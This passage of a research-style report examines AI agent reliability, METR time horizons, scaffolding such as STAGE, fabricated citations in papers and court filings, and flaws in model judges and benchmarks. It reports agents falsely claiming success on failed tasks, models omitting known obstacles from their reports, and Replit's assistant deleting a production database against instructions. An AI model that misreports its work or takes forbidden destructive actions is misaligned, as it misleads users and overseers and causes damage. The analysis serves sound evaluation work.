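Part of this result depends on the study's definition of consistency. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, but so does one that fails in all five. If the failing agent improves to three successes in five, it becomes more useful, but its score falls to 0.04. This measure makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it can't explain all of the gap between accuracy and reliability. Still, the study is better evidence that agents remain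 erratic than that they have become little more dependable for users. Pass^k measures dependability more directly because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

The study also used only one agent design per benchmark, and another design might behave differently.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures to find the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

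METR's original measurements showed the horizon doubling about every four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements with tasks that take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is very fast, but by definition a model still fails about half the tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon.

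The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR's report, gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours in early 2026. That is nearly ten times GPT-5's, so agents have become more dependable on tasks of a given length as well as more capable on long ones.

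Even 80% is low for unattended work. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a task length of about half a minute. This is only an illustration, because METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort it.

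In METR's data, GPT-5's successes and failures also clustered by task. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The rate at which time horizons are growing is more certain than their length. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertainty in the human completion times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or a reduction as large as 60%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

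The horizons come mainly from self-contained software tasks that a program can score. METR's November tests also included tasks that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports.

Agents also do worse on tasks from ordinary research work. The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a series about agents inside the company, estimates that their success on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. These task lengths aren't directly comparable with METR's, because an employee who knows a project works faster than the outsiders METR times. Naam reports that this difference might be as much as tenfold, but even that would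 explain only part of the gap.

### Letting software control the procedure

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, tested a way to make agents more reliable without changing the model. Working at the bank BMO, they used a language model to help turn each written procedure into a chart of small steps, which they reviewed and fixed before the test. At each step, the model gets only the rules and tools for that step. Ordinary software checks that the result has the required form, stores the facts and moves to the next permitted step.

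In the comparison version, the same model received the whole procedure and managed the work itself. The table shows the share of cases each version completed correctly in all three runs, for two of the four models tested.

| Workflow | GPT-5.6 Luna, alone | GPT-5.6 Luna, STAGE | Claude Haiku 4.5, alone | Claude Haiku 4.5, STAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse | 88.0% | 95.5% | 79.0% | 88.5% |
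| Retail | 37.5% | 65.0% | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 32.5% | 92.5% | 25.0% | 72.5% |
| Card and payment disputes ("Smart Dispute") | 54.0% | 96.0% | 24.0% | 90.0% |
| Payslip fraud | 21.6% | 68.6% | 17.6% | 82.4% |

Agents did better with STAGE in all 18 combinations of model and workflow, by 7.5 to 66 percentage points. Errors added up in the longest dispute procedures, where agents working alone carried out 46% to 70% of the required operations on average but never completed a whole procedure correctly. With STAGE, they completed the whole procedure correctly 70% to 91% of the time.

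Luo and colleagues also ran ablations on two workflows, changing one part of the design at a time. When they showed the model the complete policy at every step, the rate of success in all three runs fell by 22.5 to 74 points. When they let the model choose the next step, it fell by 12 to 56 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the telecom tasks, either change alone removed the entire gain, so a developer who adopts only half of the design may see no gain.

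This is strong evidence for procedures that someone can write down in advance, but weaker evidence for open-ended work such as research, where the next step depends on what the agent finds. Luo and colleagues chose inexpensive models, and stronger ones may gain less because they can follow a long policy unaided. STAGE also usually cost more to run, and the researchers didn't measure the work of building and maintaining the charts. If a chart contains a mistake, the software will enforce it every time.

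### Checks, retries and training

Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8 27B succeeded on 51.7% of single attempts but completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts. Allowing up to 20 attempts could raise the model's success rate by almost 38 percentage points if the developer could recognise a correct result and undo every failed attempt.

The benchmark restores the database before each attempt, and its program checks the final records against the correct ones. Few businesses can do both. In real customer service, a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong person. Programming comes closer to the benchmark's conditions because developers can run tests on the code and discard a bad version, although tests catch only the faults they cover.

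Retries also don't help with tasks an agent always gets wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 failed all three attempts at each of the 18 *DMAIC-Bench* tasks.

A second agent is a weak check on the first if it makes the same mistakes. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

Training agents on checked outcomes can raise their success rate. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8 27B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only when the final records passed every check. Its success rate on single attempts rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's. The much smaller Qwen3.5 9B rose from 5.7% to 13.3% with a lighter form of the same training. Both models were trained and tested in the same simulated environment, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

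### Limits on tools and human approval

The evidence for these two safeguards is weaker. STAGE limits the tools available at each step, but its ablations left those limits in place, so they don't show how much the limits contributed. They also don't show how much STAGE's checks on the form of each result contributed.

There is a clear reason to limit an agent's tools, even without a measured effect. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent without permission to delete the database could not have done so, even if it misread its instructions. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules through permissions and separate checks that the agent can't override. Such limits reduce the damage from an error, but they don't make the agent more likely to finish the task.

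People often redirect agents during long tasks. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks needing four to eight hours of human work involved at least one human intervention. This was not a controlled comparison, so some of those tasks might have succeeded without intervention. Redirecting an agent is also different from approving its actions in advance. Testing approval properly would mean giving the same agent the same tasks with and without it, then counting the errors reviewers stopped, the errors they let through and the time they spent.

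Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone and fails unpredictably.

### False reports of success

An agent can fail at a task and then report that it succeeded. This hallucination about its own work is especially harmful because it removes the user's reason to check.

Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their main fault. In one group, the agent changed a record but left it in the wrong state, sometimes while reporting success. This group made up 27.8% of o3-pro's failures and 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's. Since o3-pro also failed far more often, about 22% of all its attempts ended this way, compared with about 0.7% of Claude's.

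That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean false reports have almost disappeared. Of Claude's failures, 96.4% fell into another group, in which the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search. Some agents in this group carried on as if the action had worked. Many failed attempts ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a company can't find these failures by looking for crashes or error messages and has to compare the records with what the user asked for.

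OpenAI's models have both improved and regressed in how accurately they report their work. GPT-6 Astra misreported its coding work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. These models differ in many ways, so the comparisons don't show how much training against false claims helps. Li and colleagues' training comes closer to a controlled test because it starts from the same model and gives no reward for claims of success that the records don't support. But a higher success rate doesn't show whether the trained model became more honest about its remaining failures.

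## Do the gains show in real use?

Invented references in scientific papers became much more common between 2023 and early 2026, even as model error rates fell on most tests. Court cases involving citations invented by AI also multiplied until early 2026 but have since declined, which may be the first sign that better models are reducing errors in the public record.

### More use, fewer errors per use

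The number of errors that reach readers is the product of three factors:

errors that get through = uses × errors per use × share of errors that nobody catches.

Developers' tests measure only the second factor. The table uses invented numbers for a field that publishes 100,000 papers a year, where more and more researchers let a model write their reference lists.

| | First year | Later, typical model | Later, leading model |
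|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with references written by AI | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Invented references per such paper | 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Share that nobody catches | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Invented references published | 500 | 5,000 | 250 |

With the typical later model, each AI-written list contains 96% fewer invented references than in the first year, but journals publish ten times as many invented references overall. Most of the increase comes from wider use. The rest comes from less careful checking, which is plausible when errors are so rare that most checks find nothing. If people still missed only 10% of the errors, journals would publish 1,000 invented references, twice as many as in the first year. If everyone used the leading model, journals would publish fewer than in the first year, even with the less careful checking.

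Reliability in real use depends on the average error rate of the models people use, many of which are old or free. The newest models seldom invent references in short literature reviews. But according to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a Columbia University team reported in September 2026 that 26 models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked for. The choice of models and prompts probably explains much of that difference.

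The number of errors per use also depends on how much a model writes. Liu and colleagues found longer citation lists in newer models' legal drafts, so a draft can contain as many false citations as before even if each citation is less likely to be false.

### Three audits of published references

A program can check millions of references, which makes them useful for measuring hallucinations in real documents. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited preprints (papers released before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and journal articles from PubMed Central. Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia published two further audits, one in The Lancet covering biomedical papers and one in PNAS covering other sciences.

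| | Four archives | The Lancet | PNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, from 2020 to 2025 | 2.5 million, from January 2023 to February 2026 | 500,000, from January 2023 to March 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier | 21.6 million with a DOI |
| Check on false positives | Comparison with the years before ChatGPT | Three reviewers examined 500 entries and the system was right on 91% | Two experts examined 400 flagged references and confirmed 85.8% |
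| Invented references | About 147,000 in 2025 (estimate) | 4,046 in 2,810 papers | 1,135 in 619 papers |

Zhao and colleagues' program looked up each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and corrected titles the program had misread. The program searched again and checked any references still unmatched against Google Scholar.

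Some genuine references fail such a search because of formatting errors or because no database lists the work. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before ChatGPT, rather than labeling individual references as fake. For example, if 1% of references failed to match before 2023 and 1.4% did later, they would attribute the extra 0.4% of references to hallucination.

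By August 2025, this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues reached their 2025 estimate of 146,932 by assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year.

The method assumes that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. For example, if researchers began citing very recent work more often, before databases had listed it, the method would count some of those references as hallucinated. But an ordinary indexing problem is a less likely explanation, because the share was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 and later rose most in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing.

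The Columbia team's Lancet audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), classified individual references instead. It compared each reference with the record for its PubMed identifier, then filtered out formatting errors and informally shortened titles. It searched four databases for the remaining titles and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases had it. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

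The PNAS audit covered physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. Business News This Week reports that the share in those fields rose from one paper in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 650 in 2025 and one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026.

False positives can't explain these increases. About 9% of the references flagged in the Lancet audit, or roughly 360, were probably genuine. Spread evenly over the period, they would amount to 1.5 per 10,000 papers. That is more than a third of the 2023 rate of about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers but less than 3% of the early 2026 rate of 56.9, so removing them would make the rise proportionally larger.

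The audits disagree much more about the total. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers added to PubMed Central in August 2025 alone contained 8,140 hallucinated references, twice as many as the Columbia team found there in more than three years. One likely reason is that the Columbia team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so the team could check a fake reference only if a person or software had attached a real paper's identifier to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report made this point and cited a materials science article with at least nine invented references, which the Columbia audit could not have covered.

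The Columbia figures are therefore best read as minimum counts, which are good evidence that fake references have increased but poor evidence of how many exist. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, also told Retraction Watch that the Lancet letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

The latest audits still provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. A paper published in March 2026 was therefore probably written in 2025, perhaps with a model that was already old. If newer models are reducing the problem, the effect should start to appear in papers published in late 2026.

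### What the audits can't tell about the cause

None of the three audits proves which model wrote a given reference, or that a model wrote it at all. The Columbia team lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes of fabricated references in biomedicine. CIDRAP describes 11 papers in one surgical journal, on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria, that shared two core coauthors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. A paper mill may well use a language model too, but a more accurate model wouldn't stop it from selling such papers.

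Zhao and colleagues have the best statistical evidence that AI is a major cause of hallucinated references. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts looked more AI-assisted had more hallucinated references, and so did subfields with more AI-assisted writing (the correlation across subfields was 0.44). This evidence is indirect, because hurried or inexperienced researchers may both use AI more and check their references less.

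Most affected papers contain only a few fake references. In the Lancet audit, 91% of them had one or two, and Topaz considers many of these cases honest mistakes by people who didn't check what an AI tool had written. A small group of papers has many more. In the PNAS audit, 27 of the 619 affected papers accounted for more than a third of all the fake references. The Lancet audit includes a paper in which 18 of the 30 references appear to be invented.

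Occasionally the tool that produced the errors is known. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that PNAS published in September 2025 and retracted in July 2026. The two researchers who wrote the commentary said they had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references don't appear in public databases. Ordinary reference software does the same job by copying the official record for each identifier, so the researchers could have avoided the errors without a better model.

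### Court cases

Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about material that AI invented, usually fake citations. The database grew from 99 cases in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*) to 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

A running total can only grow, so the number of new cases is more informative. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

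Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) uses the same database to argue that the problem is accelerating, because the United States had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. The two accounts are compatible because cases rose so much during 2025 that the first half of 2026 could be well above the 2025 average even though the worldwide count had begun to fall.

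Some of the recent fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the total at 690 in mid-December. Courts could hardly have decided another 254 cases in the last two weeks of the year, so Charlotin presumably added many of the 2025 cases later. The figures for recent quarters could grow in the same way.

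The decline also isn't universal. Courtready.ca, a separate Canadian database, recorded 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026).

None of these counts is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many of those contained mistakes. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if the court discusses the use of AI in more than passing, and generally only if the court finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore leaves out fake citations that the other side misses and those that a judge notices but doesn't mention in a decision. Even if filings stayed the same, the count would rise if judges became more suspicious and fall if they tired of writing about the problem.

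Collections also differ in their standards for inclusion. Barrister Matthew Lee's British collection reached 100 entries in October 2026, but Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it includes suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

Measuring the actual rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings, much as the audits do for scientific papers. Repeating this each year would show whether filings were improving, and the result wouldn't depend on how alert the courts were.

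The databases are more useful for showing who makes these errors and what kind they are. People without a lawyer account for 60% of the US cases, according to Legal Reader, and 83% of the Canadian decisions examined, according to Droit-inc. Many of them probably use free chatbots, the kind in which Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement. Legal Reader also reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. A program that only checks whether a case exists would therefore miss nearly half of the errors.

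### How many errors do checkers catch?

Most of the evidence on the third factor, the share of errors that nobody catches, comes from scientific publishing. Zhao and colleagues compared the papers arXiv accepted with 30,981 that its moderators rejected. By August 2025 the hallucination rate was 4.5 times as high in the rejected papers. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still got through. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these papers for other faults.

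Peer review caught few of the remaining errors. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals. They estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Reviewers may have caught few of the other 14.7%, since researchers often revise their reference lists before publication.

The Columbia team's comparison of medical preprints with journal articles looks more favourable to journals. Business News This Week gives rates of 37.2 per 10,000 for medRxiv preprints and 16.4 for peer-reviewed articles. But the two groups contain different papers by different people, and weak preprints may never reach a journal. Following the same papers from preprint to publication gives better evidence of what review removes.

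Prestigious journals offer only limited protection. Zhao and colleagues found markedly lower rates in the top tenth of PubMed Central journals by scientific impact and markedly higher rates in the bottom tenth, but no consistent pattern in between. Published errors also tend to stay in the record. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the Columbia team's Lancet audit.

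Expert knowledge of AI isn't enough to prevent these mistakes. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers had inserted a fake citation, which got past several reviews before an editor noticed it. Hiltzik describes an expert's statement in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude had given the wrong title and authors for a cited paper. Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, filed the statement in court without noticing the errors.

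Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US appeals court removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case after his court issued an order containing a nonexistent precedent, made-up extracts from a law and statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool to draft the order. These cases show that errors can get past professionals, but not how often, because we know only about the errors that someone later caught.

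Undetected errors also make later checks less reliable. When a published paper cites a work that doesn't exist, Google Scholar may create an entry for it, and someone who looks up the reference may then find what seems to be a record of the work. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries in all four archives. Their program accepted a title if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it, so it may have counted some widely copied fakes as genuine.

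All of this concerns citations, which are unusually easy to check. Zhao and colleagues argue that errors are probably more common in writing that has no comparable index, such as policy memos and clinical notes. The inference is reasonable, but they didn't measure errors there. A person who asks a chatbot about a symptom and acts on the answer usually leaves no public document to audit.

### Automated checks at journals

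Publishers could improve the third factor without waiting for better models. The Columbia team recommends automatically checking every reference list before peer review. This would probably add little work for editors, since the PNAS audit flagged only one paper in about 800, although submissions are likely to contain more fakes than published papers. About one flagged reference in seven would be a false alarm, so an editor should ask for an explanation before rejecting a paper.

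Some journals already do this. 李 and 梅 cite a spokesperson for the Science family of journals, who said that they check references with automated tools and had not yet found an invented reference in any paper they had published. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the tools work, since those journals are highly selective and might have had few invented references anyway. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with suspect references to the researchers who wrote them, while PLOS was still considering a system for all its journals.

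A randomised trial could measure how well the check works. A publisher would run it on a randomly chosen half of its submissions and handle the rest as usual. Someone who didn't know which group each paper belonged to would count the invented references in the published articles from both groups. The publisher would also need to record false alarms and the time spent on them. The same design would work for a chatbot, with half its users randomly assigned a version that checks its citations before showing an answer.

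Such a trial should also consider how much each fake reference matters. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" because it counted a reference that supports a paper's conclusions the same as one mentioned in passing. The Columbia team's next project partly addresses this objection. The team is screening up to 12 million medical papers, and experts will grade how much several hundred of the fake references affect the papers that cite them.

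## Why is the evidence for particular methods thin?

Few studies of methods for reducing hallucinations change one thing at a time, test a current model, and also include enough questions to detect a realistic improvement. Grading adds uncertainty because both model judges and the people who write the reference answers make mistakes.

A convincing test would give a current model the same requests with and without the method, and change nothing else. The requests would be new, so the model could not have seen the answers in training, and numerous enough to detect an improvement of the expected size. Graders of known accuracy would mark the replies without knowing which were produced with the method. The test would measure something users care about, such as how many false citations remain in the finished document, and a second team would repeat it.

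### Several changes at once

Developers are best placed to run such tests, but they usually change a model's data, size, training and tools together and rarely publish ablations. GPT-6 Astra was one example.

Ablations take a lot of work. A developer who makes five changes needs 2⁵ = 32 versions of the model to test every combination. Removing one change at a time takes only six versions, including the complete one, but the results can be misleading when the changes depend on each other. On the telecom tasks in Luo and colleagues' study of STAGE, undoing either of two design choices removed the entire gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, so adding the two effects together would give twice the actual improvement.

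Developers also combine methods on purpose. In a November 2025 update to his first safety report, Bengio says developers place safeguards in training, in the finished product and after release, so that one can catch what another misses. This protects users, but the error rate of the whole system doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes. Bengio found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use, partly because rapid releases make realistic testing difficult. His finding covers safeguards against both misuse and factual errors.

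Comparisons between products also make it hard to isolate the cause of a difference. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished physics problems. With web search available, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 in OpenAI's Codex software, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The gap could come from the models, the software around them or chance.

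### Small models and private tests

Outside researchers can change one thing at a time in models they can download, but they mostly use small ones. The main experiments on training for abstention used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest model in Mirzaei's comparison of self-checking methods had 7 billion. *Unjamming Deferrals* (November 2026), a paper on a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy, tested a model with only 3 billion.

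Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. In Mirzaei's tests, letting a model choose among its own answers was a much smaller disadvantage at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. Much stronger open-weight models exist, and Bengio put the best of them less than a year behind the leading closed models in November 2025. The main obstacle to testing methods on them is therefore probably the cost of running and training them.

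Developers often test their best models on private questions, so outsiders can't rerun the tests. They also change the tests between releases, as OpenAI's conflicting figures for GPT-5's thinking model show.

Keeping questions and answers private stops models from learning them in training, but it also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the grading. The official answers to CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics challenges, are secret. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists work out their own solutions to 56 of the challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the full set was 32.3%. On the 56, with the wording unchanged, it scored 82.6% against the physicists' solutions.

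The 14 missing challenges can't explain the gap, because Sol would have scored about 66% even if it had failed all of them. Ansari and colleagues think most of the gap comes from differences in grading, but without the official answers they can't show where the two sets of grades differ.

### How accurate are model judges?

Tests of long answers and of faithfulness to documents usually rely on a model judge, and the judge's accuracy varies greatly by task. Researchers often measure that accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

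In *Unjamming Deferrals*, agreement (kappa) between GPT-5.4 and human raters was 0.40 on whether the chatbot's answers stayed within its documents, but only 0.14 on whether the answers were correct. GPT-5.4 gave higher scores for correctness, averaging 1.44 out of 2 against the raters' 1.24.

Other judges do much better. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its model judges agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On validity, kappa was 0.82 between the judge and the experts and 0.82 to 0.91 between pairs of experts.

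An AI judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is less impressive when the experts often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. The study also used only ten pairs of reports, which is too few to show much about how well GPT-5.5 judges them.

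Even an automated judge that usually agrees with people can distort a result. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters gave the same verdict on 88.3% of GPT-4o's legal answers. But the judge marked many correct answers wrong because they lacked detail. It marked 37.9% of the answers wrong overall, compared with 28.0% for the human raters.

These figures imply that the judge marked 15% of the correct answers as wrong and caught 97% of the wrong ones. If a new method halved a model's true error rate from 10% to 5%, the same judge would report a fall from about 23% to 19%, a relative reduction of only 18%. A method that made answers less specific might appear to raise the error rate, because this judge penalises missing detail.

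Judges also have biases unrelated to accuracy. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the order of two answers affects a judge's choice and that judges favour their own text. Later work linked this bias towards their own text to how familiar the text is to the judge. If one model rewrites another's answers and then grades them, its score may partly reflect a bias towards its own wording.

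### Several judges, the same mistakes

Researchers often add more judges to cancel out individual errors, but this works poorly when the judges make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this on pairs of answers for which people had already established the better one. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

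n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together were therefore worth about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as similar as those of three models from Google.

Ignoring this overlap can produce false findings. When Hossain and colleagues counted each vote from ten smaller judges as separate evidence, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each question once.

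The problem extends to medical answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a specialised grading model made on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. Three general language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. A sample of answers checked by people is therefore more useful than another similar judge.

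### Wrong answer keys

Human experts also make mistakes when they write the reference answers. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. After consulting the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found that Astra was right each time and the original solutions contained subtle errors.

Ansari and colleagues looked for such errors systematically in six physics benchmarks. They classified 308 apparent model errors.

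| Source of the apparent error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| Correct answer marked wrong | 95 | 31% |
| Confirmed mistake by the model | 19 | 6% |

In one case, the model calculated the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

Models may also have been wrong in some of the other 94% of cases in the table, because when a question was ambiguous or its reference answer was wrong, the auditors blamed the benchmark whether or not the model had also made a mistake. For four of the six benchmarks, they looked only at questions on which every attempt had failed, so they could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct because of a faulty answer key. The corrected scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

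Factual questions are probably easier to write correctly than physics problems, but even a few bad reference answers distort the results once models make few errors. Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are faulty, roughly as in the original SimpleQA, and a new method halves a model's error rate on the other questions from 2% to 1%. If the model's correct answers never match the faulty references, its measured error rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.0%, so the method appears to remove about a fifth of the errors instead of half.

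### Leaked questions

Public test questions can end up in training data, and a model can then repeat a memorised answer. Models score significantly lower on new problems of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) take this as a likely sign that leaked questions raised the original scores.

Leaked test questions can make a method look weaker or stronger than it is. If the model has already memorised most of the answers, the method has few errors to remove and looks weaker. A method looks stronger if it involves training on data that contains the test questions.

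A similar problem arises without any leak when many researchers use the same benchmark to choose between methods, because they tend to keep the ones that suit its particular questions. Bean and colleagues compare this to repeatedly tuning a model on the same practice set.

Leaks are not inevitable, since Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between scores on the public and private parts of AA-Omniscience. Unpublished questions are safer, but they don't stay unseen for long. Some physicists who contributed to *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to help solve their own problems, and one solution was published after testing ended.

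### How many questions are enough?

Small samples can produce misleading results even if the grading is perfect. To compare error rates of p₁ and p₂ on two separate groups of questions, a researcher needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

questions in each group. This gives the test 80% power, meaning it will detect a real difference of that size 80% of the time. If there is no real difference, it will wrongly report one 5% of the time.

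| True error rates | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
| 10% and 8% | About 3,200 |
| 10% and 9% | About 13,500 |
| 1% and 0.5% | About 4,700 |

Detecting a drop in the error rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about eleven times as many questions as detecting a drop from 10% to 5%, so tests need more questions as models improve.

Testing both systems on the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed, because only those on which their results differ provide evidence. If a method corrects 3% of all answers and introduces errors into another 1%, the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, and about 780 questions are enough. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, the researcher still needs about 3,200.

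In other respects, *TheoPhysEval* comes close to a convincing test of web search. Chandra and colleagues gave the same agents the same unpublished problems with and without search, and graded numerical answers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems with search and 46 without. Its results differed on only three problems, all of which it solved only with search. If search made no difference, three such results would all go the same way a quarter of the time, so this difference could easily be chance.

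GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 21 problems with search and 26 without. Search probably didn't make it worse at physics. Much of the difference came from a set of linked problems, where one sign error early in the run with search made several later answers wrong. Each agent also had only one run in each condition.

A much larger version would be affordable to run but hard to write. Astra's run with search cost $116, so 3,200 problems would cost about $7,400 at the same rate. But a typical problem takes a leading expert up to about a day to solve, and someone has to check each solution.

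Claims from the same response are linked in a similar way. HalluHard takes five claims from each response. If errors within a response had a correlation of 0.2, 1,500 claims would provide as much information as about 830 independent ones, according to Hossain and colleagues' formula.

### When a test finds no errors

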